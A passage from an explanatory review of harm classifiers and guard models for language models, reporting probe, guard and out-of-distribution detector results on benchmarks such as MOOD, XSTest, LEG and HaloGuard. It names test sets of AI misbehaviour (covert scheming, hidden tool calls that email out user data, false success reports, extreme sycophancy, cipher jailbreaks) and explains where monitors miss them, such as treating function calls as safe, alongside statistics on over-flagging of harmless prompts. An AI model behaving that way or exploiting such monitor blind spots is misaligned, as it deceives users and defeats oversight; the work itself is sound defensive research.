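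| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, twins | Harmful twins caught | Harmless twins flagged | XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 100% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 94.3% | 81.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 100% | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 94.3% | 68.6% | 0.0% |

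The probes caught nearly all the harmful twins but also flagged most of the harmless ones, as a detector of dangerous topics would. The Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, but it would have seemed almost perfect if tested only on harmful prompts and XSTest.

Even so, the probes responded to more than the topic, since the harmful request in a pair scored higher 83–93% of the time. But scores also vary between topics. Suppose the harmful and harmless malware requests score 14 and 12, and the harmful and harmless fraud requests score 11 and 9. Any threshold that catches the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using other pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 23–33%.

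Schwarz then trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations, with the same training prompts and the same rule for setting the threshold: logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, and a small neural network. They flagged only 0–21% of the harmless twins, but they also caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. The choice of classifier alone changed the main error from false alarms to misses.

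Classifiers that used only word or character sequences fell further, from AUROCs of 0.976–0.987 on the broad test to 0.535–0.567 on the twins. They also wrongly flagged no more than 4.8% of XSTest, so a classifier can have a low false positive rate there without understanding harm. The activation probes had AUROCs of 0.70–0.86 on the twins, which suggests that they had learned something beyond the vocabulary of AdvBench.

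The activations contain more of the distinction than these probes used. When Schwarz trained classifiers on three of the models' activations for labelled twins, AUROC rose to 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs. But word-based classifiers trained on twins also reached about 0.95, so the pairs contain wording cues that have little to do with understanding a request's purpose.

Broader training data may offer a more realistic improvement. Schwarz fitted two other methods to 3,008 requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories, with no twins among the requests. Both methods give less weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot. With thresholds set on separate data, they caught 87–97% of the harmful twins in the main set and flagged 13–26% of the harmless ones. On the other three sets, they caught 56–91% of the harmful twins and flagged 5–14% of the harmless ones. Both methods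 come closer to a concept of harm than the original probes did, but the prompt format and the way of combining tokens also changed.

Only one person labelled the twins, although an automated judge agreed with 94.2% of the individual labels. The judge rated the two requests as similarly framed in only 72.1% of pairs, so the pairs may differ in more than harmfulness.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

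Training on many datasets reduces the problem but does not remove it. In Fomin's tests on held-out datasets, described earlier, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench. The HarmBench result is still far better than the 7.5% caught by the Llama 8B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

The probe correctly labelled most unfamiliar harmless prompts, including 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca. Together with its low recall on HarmBench, this fits a probe that labels unfamiliar prompts safe by default. However, it wrongly flagged 17.4% of a set of emails from the energy company Enron. Some of the attacks in the training data were hidden in emails, so the probe may have treated the email format itself as evidence of an attack.

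Recall on a new dataset also depended on details unrelated to harm. Reading the activations at a different token raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered recall on a set of email attacks from 71% to 29%. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when Fomin left out one of the datasets. Yet deleting all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts caused the fall in performance. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions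 that best identified the datasets, helped little.

Fomin's comparison also included two prompt-injection detectors that different developers had built from the same language model. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught no directly harmful requests, which it wasn't designed to detect. Deepset's caught 99.8% of malicious prompts but also flagged 82.4% of harmless ones. Detectors built from the same model for the same task can therefore default to nearly opposite answers on unfamiliar data.

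### Asking the model before reading the probe

A language model may recognise harm that a probe on its activations misses. *False Sense of Security* also tested three of the models by asking them directly whether each prompt was harmful. They correctly labelled 96.5–99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly prompts. The test did not include the cleaned prompts, so it does not show whether the models would have avoided the probes' false alarms.

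David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether a probe works better when the model is told to classify the prompt. They appended a short instruction to the user's text, read the activations at its end, and then discarded the instruction so it would not affect the model's reply. As in Fomin's earlier tests, they tested the probe on a dataset it was not trained on.

Instructing the model to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the average AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.2 points on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 points on Qwen 3.5 9B, where there was less room for improvement. The gains were largest on datasets that had been difficult, such as HarmBench, where AUROC with Llama rose from about 0.81 to 0.91.

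The instruction didn't have to mention harm to improve the probe. Telling the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised the average by 3.6 points on Llama and 2.7 on Gemma. Naming the real classes helped mainly at a false positive rate of 1%. David and Fomin attribute most of the gain to the classification format and don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself.

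## Guard models tested on failures left out of training

Testing how a guard model treats unfamiliar harm requires examples of harm that were absent from its training data. Feng and colleagues point out that these are hard to find for published guards, because developers train them on very large safety datasets. Any new failure that researchers publicise is also likely to enter the next generation's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guards on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of it. They call this benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

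### How MOOD keeps failures out of training

The prompts in the 85,164 training conversations all come from one public dataset, HH-RLHF, and a language model wrote both the safe and the unsafe replies. Because the two classes mostly share an origin, the guards have less chance to rely on cues to the source dataset, which Fomin's classifier could identify. Each guard is a pretrained language model with an added classification layer. The main results use Google's Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters.

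The base model's pretraining data surely included text about insecure code and deception, so "unfamiliar" in MOOD means only that a kind of failure is missing from the labelled conversations. Feng and colleagues argue that this is the relevant sense, since a guard learns from its labels which behaviours count as unsafe.

To check for leaks, Feng and colleagues described the defining property of each test set to a second language model, which looked for that property in samples of the training and test data. It found the property in 92.8–100% of each test set. In the guards' training data, it found most of the properties in under 3% of conversations, but controlling replies in 7.8%. Feng and colleagues attributed the training-data matches mainly to errors by the judging model. If the 7.8% figure were right, though, the training data would contain about 6,600 controlling replies.

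The results below use the 1% false positive rate described earlier.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Matches in training data | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | Gives harmful replies like those in training | Not applicable | 90.8% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers users into behaviour that damages them | 7.8% | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users at the expense of the truth | 0.3% | 49.9% |
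| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised request, such as one written in a cipher | 2.9% | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans covert harm in its written reasoning | 0.4% | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly makes a call nobody asked for, such as emailing out the user's data | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Missing tools | Claims success after a tool call fails, or invents a tool | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security hole | 0.6% | 0.0% |

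The published average of 38.8% includes the familiar set. The seven unfamiliar sets average 31.3%, or 22.8% without the controlling replies.

Recall depended heavily on the type of conversation. The guard caught an average of 56.6% of the conversations in the controlling, sycophancy and scheming sets, which pair familiar kinds of prompt with unusual replies. It caught an average of 12.4% in the other four sets, where the prompts are unusual too.

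The guard had clearly learned something about harm. It rarely flagged safe replies to prompts from the same collection, so it must have learned features of the unsafe conversations that carry over to some new failures. But those features may be general signs of malice or danger. In one sycophancy example, a user boasts of having murdered 13 people and the assistant responds with admiration. A guard could flag this without having learned anything about sycophancy. In another, the assistant praises a user for asking whether spark plugs need calibration, which gives such a guard much less to detect.

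Some of the misses may not be mistakes. The audit defines a jailbreak by the user's message alone, so a conversation can count as one even if the reply is harmless. In one conversation from the jailbreak set, the user asks a plain question about disputing a card charge and the reply advises honesty, so a guard would be right to pass it. Harmless replies cannot explain the results on tools or code, where nearly every conversation matched a description of the assistant's own misconduct.

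### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD includes one set of unfamiliar harmless conversations, made by machine-translating 500 familiar safe ones into Swahili. The guard flagged none of these and none of the 1,998 conversations with insecure code. It passed both harmless and harmful unfamiliar content, as a classifier that defaults to "safe" would.

The guard flagged fewer conversations in both sets than expected from the threshold alone. If it had scored them like familiar safe conversations, it would have flagged about 1% of each set, or 20 coding conversations and five Swahili ones. One possible reason is that some familiar safe conversations touch on dangerous subjects and trigger a few harm features, while ordinary code requests and translated small talk trigger almost none.

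Another possible explanation for the Swahili result is that Gemma may know enough Swahili for the guard to have understood the conversations and correctly judged them safe. Translating the 784 familiar unsafe conversations into Swahili would separate the two explanations, because only a guard that understood Swahili would still catch most of them. MOOD also lacks harmless versions of its tool and code sets, such as secure code or honest reports of failed calls.

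A strict threshold alone can make "safe" the default, as the earlier calculation for image classifiers showed. But when Feng and colleagues loosened the threshold slightly, to allow a false positive rate of 2%, the published average rose only from 38.8% to 44.1%.

They also trained five guards and used the highest of the five scores for each conversation, hoping that the guards would disagree about unfamiliar text. The guards' scores were highly correlated, and recall on the seven unfamiliar sets averaged 29.5%, slightly worse than for the single guard. The same data and procedure therefore produced much the same gaps in each training run.

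### Did the guard learn that function calls are safe?

Feng and colleagues give a more specific explanation for the tool results. They write that function calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat all function calls as safe. The documentation for their software package, MOOD Bench, also lists function-calling conversations among the familiar ones used for calibration.

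On this account, the guard missed deceptive tool calls because it used a shortcut, treating the format of a function call as evidence of safety, rather than because it used a default. Rajan and Lee found something similar in image detectors, where evidence for "real" outweighed evidence for "fake".

This explanation fits both tool-call sets but not the other results. The insecure-code conversations contain ordinary programming requests without the markers of a function call, and the guard's recall on them was even lower. The rule would have to be something like "technical text is safe" to cover them, and it still would not explain why the guard missed half or more of the sycophantic, jailbroken and scheming conversations.

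Guards from other developers also do badly on tool use. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested three guards that were trained on prompts and replies. The test used ATBench, a benchmark of agent trajectories, which record an AI system's actions and tool calls over many steps. Results are given as F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only if a classifier catches most harmful inputs and most of the inputs it flags are harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 7.3, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 9.8 and 8.3. So the problem is not limited to guards trained on MOOD's data, although these guards may have a safe-side shortcut of their own.

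Pham and colleagues then rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and an agent's tool log. Training the smallest Qwen3Guard on these raised its ATBench score from 9.8 to 66.4 and barely changed its scores on ordinary prompts and replies. The ATBench score rose only to 42.6 without a training objective that makes the model's activations similar for different versions of the same case. The original guard's ability to detect harm was evidently tied to the formats it had been trained on. But the new training data included agent logs, so ATBench tested the retrained guard on a new style of log, not an entirely new format.

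*Safety-Flag* compares guards with general-purpose language models on seven safety benchmarks. It reports that guards raise fewer false alarms, but several miss more harm outside their documented coverage. Guards that label content safe by default would show both effects.

The function-call explanation could be tested directly by putting a familiar harmful reply inside a conversation with a successful function call. If the call lowered the guard's score for "unsafe", the call would be acting as evidence of safety. If the score stayed the same, the guard probably missed the deception because it had no feature for deception. Feng and colleagues do not report this test, and both explanations could be true.

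### Measuring how unfamiliar a conversation is

To go with the guard, Feng and colleagues tested two main kinds of detector for unfamiliar conversations, both fitted only to safe ones.

One uses Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each activation normally varies. For a conversation with activations z, it is

D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)],

where μ is the average over safe training conversations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to D² in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

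*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) explains that text classifiers can measure a text's distance to the nearest labelled class or, without class labels, to the centre of all the familiar data. Feng and colleagues use a single centre for all safe conversations. The main weakness of a single centre, according to *Rainproof* (2022), is that the data may form several clusters. If recipes are in one cluster and tax questions in another, the centre lies between them, and unfamiliar text that falls in the gap will look normal.

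The other detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | earlier tokens)],

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict whole safe conversations, then treated high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text.

Because perplexity averages over tokens, it can miss a short anomaly in a long conversation. If every token in a 100-token text has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.0. If five of the tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, it rises only to about 2.4. In MOOD's sycophancy examples, surprising words of praise appear throughout the reply, whereas a deceptive tool call differs from an honest one in only a few tokens. Perplexity therefore helped with sycophancy but not with deceptive tool calls.

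Neither perplexity nor Mahalanobis distance is reliable in general. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022), a summarisation model trained on one news dataset had lower perplexity on a different news dataset than on its own. In tests with a small language model, *AP-OOD* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 77.6% for perplexity and 67.8% for Mahalanobis distance. On posts from the forum 4chan, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance was 35.3%, meaning it usually ranked the posts as more normal than the familiar text.

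The trained guard's last-token activations worked better in MOOD than the original Gemma model's, despite the doubts Li and colleagues raise about using a classifier's features to detect unfamiliar inputs. Average recall on the seven sets was 38.1% with the guard's activations, 32.1% with Gemma's, and 31.3% for the guard without a detector.

### Adding unfamiliarity to the guard's score

Feng and colleagues combine the two kinds of score in a weighted sum:

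S = S_guard + λ S_OOD.

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar harm, and set a new threshold that again flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. When they use both detectors, S_OOD is the average of the two normalised scores.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
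| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Swahili wrongly flagged | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

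With both detectors, the published average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average over the seven unfamiliar sets rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Nearly all the improvement was on failures that the guard already caught fairly often. The MOOD Bench leaderboard lists a detection rate of 17.4% for missing tools with Mahalanobis distance, compared with 2.7% in the paper, but that still leaves more than four-fifths of these failures undetected.

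The guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations and 1.8% of those with insecure code. The detector measures how unusual a conversation's activations are, and a change of language alters them far more than a security flaw in otherwise ordinary code. The extra recall therefore did not come from recognizing harm better.

In the weighted sum, the guard's score also affects every decision. Suppose the guard gives a conversation a score of −4, λ is 0.05 and the threshold is 1. A distance of 90 adds 4.5, so the total is 0.5 and the conversation passes. It would be flagged only at a distance above 100. A confident "safe" score can therefore cancel a fairly strong sign that the conversation is unfamiliar. If the guard learned to score function calls as safe, this would be one reason the detectors helped so little with them.

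In a plot of activations from a larger guard, built on Qwen2.5 32B, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, with safe at one end and unsafe at the other. Sycophantic and controlling replies also fell near this line. Tool calls and insecure code lay well away from it, so the guard's activations contained some sign that these conversations were unusual. Yet adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall only from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools.

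Feng and colleagues reduced the Mahalanobis detector's false positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% by adding only 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit it. Average recall on the harmful sets did not change.

The formula helps explain how so few examples could matter. If 40,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili lies 200 units from the average in that direction, its distance is 200. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance there from 1 to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 200² = 21, so the distance falls to 200/√21, or about 44. The new examples hardly move the average, but they raise the variance enough that any deviation in that direction counts for much less.

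Developers can therefore correct this kind of false alarm with a few examples once they know about it. But they would have to do so for each new kind of harmless text, and each correction also makes harmful text of that kind look less unusual. After the 20 examples, the guard might have to catch a harmful conversation in Swahili on its own, though MOOD does not test this.

The detectors recognise familiar safe text and treat everything else as suspect. Trust The Typical, a system discussed in a later section, takes the same approach without a guard. Feng and colleagues also tried a model trained to follow instructions but with no specialised safety training, asking it to score each conversation against a written set of principles. It caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any version of the guard, perhaps because a written rule can cover conduct that the labelled examples do not. But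 it sometimes gave familiar safe conversations low scores, which forced a strict threshold, and its average over the seven sets was only 13.6%.

### Larger guards

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with three sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives average recall on the seven unfamiliar sets.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% |
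| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% |

Larger guards did better in both families. The smallest Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperformed the largest one without them, despite having about a twentieth of the parameters. Only Gemma 27B, the largest Gemma model, gained almost nothing from the detectors. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings, which were the same for every size, did not suit it.

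Recall varied sharply by kind of failure, which the averages don't show. From the smallest to the largest Qwen guard, recall rose from 60.8% to 86.3% on controlling replies and from 12.4% to 32.0% on jailbreaks. On the two tool-call sets, no guard caught more than 3.1% without a detector, and none caught any insecure code. A 32-billion-parameter model almost certainly represents more about software security than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, but the labelled conversations did not train it to use that knowledge when deciding what was unsafe. Greater size therefore improved recognition of harms similar to the training examples and left the default in place elsewhere.

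### More varied training data

Developers train commercial guards on many more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains. A guard trained on enough kinds might learn what they have in common and then recognise new ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues added some of the seven failure sets to the training data and measured recall on the others.

Some of the sets resemble each other, and training on hidden tool calls naturally helps with missing tools. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore be misleading, so the researchers compared two ways of using the same extra data. For each test set, they trained six guards, each with one of the other six sets added, and counted a conversation as caught by the "union" if any of the guards flagged it. They also trained a single guard, called "all-but-one", with all six other sets added. If the single guard catches more than the union,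 it must have learned something from the combined sets that no guard learned from one set alone.

| Test set (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard | Union of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
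| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

The single guard did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, where it apparently learned something more general from the variety of the data. The scheming result is more dependable, because the single guard, trained on all six other sets, caught between 69% and 82% of scheming for every base model and beat the union each time. On hidden tool calls, it did worse than the union for two of the three Qwen models.

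On most of the other sets, the single guard and the union performed about equally, or the union did better. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data helps with some failures but is not a reliable fix. However, their comparison may somewhat understate the single guard's relative performance. Each of the six guards in the union could flag a different 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the union could raise up to six times as many false alarms as the single guard. A fairer test would limit the union to 1% as well.

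The guard still caught only 1.9% of insecure code after training on every other failure in the benchmark, including both kinds of deceptive tool call. The largest Gemma guard did best, at 10.2%. A guard with a general concept of harm should recognise code that exposes its user to attack, so these guards learned something narrower from the other six sets.

Training on one more kind of harm sometimes lowered recall on another, as happened with the anomaly detector trained on shirts. Adding insecure code to the Gemma 9B guard's training data lowered its recall on scheming from 37.1% to 30.7%. The same addition lowered the smallest Qwen guard's recall on sycophancy from 40.6% to 27.8%. Most of the changes were smaller, and some may be due to chance differences between training runs.

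Every conversation in the added sets was harmful, so the guards could have learned another shortcut. A guard trained on hundreds of deceptive tool calls could catch more deception just by learning to treat error messages or certain functions as suspicious. The threshold limits false alarms only on familiar conversations, and Feng and colleagues did not test the retrained guards on honest replies to failed calls or on harmless requests for code. The gains in recall could therefore have come with more false alarms that MOOD would not detect.

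## Moderation classifiers tested on unseen harm categories and harmless lookalikes

The guards in MOOD missed most of the failures absent from their training data. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) got much better results with a far smaller classifier in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their experiment is some of the best evidence that moderation classifiers can learn something general about harm.

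### Removing four topics from the training data

Islam and Surdeanu's classifier, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain the label. The version in this experiment has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as a typical guard model. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a public dataset with harmful prompts sorted by topic. They then chose four topics at random, removed every training example on them, and trained a second version.

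| Topic | F1, full training | F1, topic removed | Recall, full training | Recall, topic removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |

The recall figures follow from the F1 scores. WildGuardMix gives these topics only to unsafe prompts, so there are no false alarms within a topic, and F1 depends only on recall R:

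F1 = 2R / (1 + R).

LEG caught at least 80% of the unsafe prompts on three of the four topics removed from its training data. A classifier that recognised only its training topics and passed everything else would have missed nearly all the unsafe prompts on the removed topics. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG had learned "higher-level semantic signals associated with unsafe behavior" rather than just memorising each topic's vocabulary.

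Less impressive explanations could account for part of this result. The training data still contained topics similar to some of those removed. For example, the researchers removed disinformation campaigns but kept a separate category for causing material harm by spreading misinformation. Copyright has no similar category, and a request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening words. Recall fell sharply on copyright, the topic least like the others, which is consistent with LEG having learned features that several harms share but copyright violations mostly lack.

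The removed prompts also came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so LEG may have relied on a common style. Tests on other datasets make it unlikely that style explains everything. The version trained on all of WildGuardMix had an F1 of 82.1 on AEGIS 2.0, another moderation dataset, compared with 86.6 for a version trained on AEGIS itself. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts, the scores were 55.3 and 68.7. But about a tenth of the AEGIS test prompts were worded almost the same as a WildGuardMix training prompt.

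More importantly, the experiment included no harmless prompts about the removed topics. A classifier that flagged anything resembling a sensitive subject would have had the same recall. Testing both versions of LEG on harmless questions about copyright law or the history of warfare would show whether the version trained on less data gives more false alarms.

### Harmless training examples and XSTest

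Islam and Surdeanu did measure false alarms for the versions trained on complete datasets. They used XSTest, which contains 200 harmful prompts and the 250 harmless ones that look dangerous. The recall figures below follow from the F1 scores and false positive rates they report. LEG-large has 304 million parameters.

| Training data | Model | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
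|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | LEG-base | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | LEG-large | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| WildGuardMix | LEG-base | 80.0% | 5.6% |
| WildGuardMix | LEG-large | 88.5% | 1.6% |
| ToxicChat | LEG-base | 62.0% | 6.8% |
| ToxicChat | LEG-large | 71.5% | 11.2% |

LEG-base raised about seven times as many false alarms when trained on AEGIS as when trained on WildGuardMix. A stricter threshold could explain some of this, because recall was also lower with WildGuardMix, but it cannot explain why LEG-large did better on both measures with WildGuardMix. The difference comes from the data more than from LEG's design. An ordinary classifier of the same size, without the word-marking task, wrongly flagged 38.8% after training on AEGIS and 5.6% after training on WildGuardMix.

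The versions trained on ToxicChat mostly made the opposite mistake, missing 28–38% of the harmful prompts. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, so we would expect a "safe" default from the proportion of labels.

The AEGIS-trained classifier also depended more on individual words. Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words in each prompt that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then classified the prompt again. On the AEGIS test set, hiding these words lowered LEG-large's F1 by 50 points when the model was trained on AEGIS and by 35 when it was trained on WildGuardMix. On the WildGuardMix test set, the drops were 17 and 10 points, respectively. Some drop is reasonable for any classifier, since the hidden words are often what makes the prompt harmful, but a larger drop suggests that the classifier relies less on the rest of the prompt.

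Harmless examples are a plausible cause of these differences, because a classifier needs harmless prompts containing words like "kill" to learn that such words alone don't make a prompt harmful. However, the datasets also differ in their harmful prompts, and Islam and Surdeanu did not vary the harmless examples while keeping the harmful ones fixed.

### Written policies for both classes

Developers can write a policy that describes the harmless examples they need. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications.

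A language model without safety training wrote requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The researchers translated and paraphrased this text, disguised some of it with known jailbreak techniques, and added ordinary conversations. They trained one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the reply. The reply classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply partway.

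A system with classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Invited testers had attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of them got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give, but that prototype also refused many more harmless requests.

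The held-out attempts used new disguises for a kind of harm that the constitution names, so they did not test unnamed harms. The classifiers are not meant to catch fraud or harassment, so "safe" is their intended default for most subjects. The 0.38-point figure comes from everyday traffic, little of which is likely to concern dangerous chemistry, so the false alarm rate for chemistry students could be much higher.

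The later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), compares classifiers at a stricter setting, where each refuses only 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. A linear probe resisted attacks almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe was trained on a larger classifier's graded scores, which carry more information than yes-or-no labels. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were similarly simple but failed on new datasets. This suggests that their training data was probably a bigger problem than their simplicity, although the two papers used different tests.

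### Matched pairs in HaloGuard

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard for user prompts released by Astroware AI. Its written policy has 2,940 subcategories, and the developers added a harmless counterpart for each harmful one. For example, a prompt about committing arson might be paired with a question about accelerants and ignition points in a fire investigation.

About 35% of the 1.26 million training prompts are harmful. Another 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and the remaining 17% cover everyday subjects. The developers separated the two harmless groups because they address different errors. The first group is meant to keep the classifier from flagging prompts such as a question about fire investigation, and the second to keep it from flagging an ordinary request because of an odd format. They also applied the same role-play frames, encodings and code blocks to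 harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier could not use these features to predict the label.

Across seven benchmarks, the smaller model (0.8 billion parameters) missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 was 90.9, while the best earlier guard in the comparison, with seven billion parameters, scored 87.0. The larger model (four billion parameters) averaged 92.1. Its miss rate is 9.6% and its false positive rate 3.5% in one table, but 7.7% and 4.7% in another.

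Much of this success was on benchmarks drawn from the same datasets as the training data. Four of the seven benchmarks are the test portions of WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and both versions of AEGIS, and the developers used the training portions of all four. They also used about 21,000 prompts derived from XSTest. The main results do not include a version trained without the matched pairs, so they don't show how much the pairs helped.

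The developers reviewed 1,420 errors and judged that 77% of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks' labels, such as marking a request for a joke about men as harmful. Correcting these lowered the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. The reviewers judged only 3% of the false alarms to be labelling mistakes. However, they applied HaloGuard's own policy, which favours a model trained on it.

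HaloGuard's results in other languages show how a classifier can default to "unsafe" when its harmless examples have too little variety. In an early version, the developers translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged harmless sentences in those scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated harmless prompts too.

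This only partly solved the problem. The table shows the smaller model's errors by language group, with each group's share of harmful training examples.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 1.4% | 22.5% |
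| Indic | 28.7% | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

HaloGuard flags about two-thirds of harmless prompts in the Hindi and Thai groups, so its high recall there is not enough to show that it recognises harm. The MOOD guard, by contrast, flagged nothing in Swahili.

The developers attribute the false alarms partly to a low share of harmful examples in the Indic and Southeast Asian data, but in their data the European and East Asian groups have even lower shares and far fewer false alarms. A shortage of harmful examples would also normally make a classifier more likely to default to "safe". The base model's weaker knowledge of some languages could be the cause, but the experiments do not test this.

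### Guards applied to another policy

A guard can perform well on common benchmarks because those benchmarks define harm in similar ways. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested guards on the rules of Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users. Their benchmark contains 2,872 prompts with replies, of which 892 break a rule. The rules cover terrorism and hate speech, but also profanity, romantic content, discussion of political figures and attempts to direct users to other platforms.

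| Model | F1 on Roblox's benchmark | F1 on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 3.5 | 88.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 15.1 | 94.4 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 23.6 | 82.6 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 25.9 | 94.9 |
| ShieldGemma 7B | 55.5 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 90.2 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 | 86.4 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 without policy-generated data | 20.3 | 77.1 |

Four of the guards scored below the F1 of about 47 that flagging every reply would give. Given how many replies broke Roblox's rules, Llama Guard's score means that it caught at most 6% of them, even if it also raised many false alarms.

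The benchmark tests knowledge of Roblox's policy as well as recognition of harm, so not all of these misses show a poor concept of harm. For example, a guard with an excellent concept of harm would allow a polite conversation about a politician, which Roblox prohibits for its own reasons.

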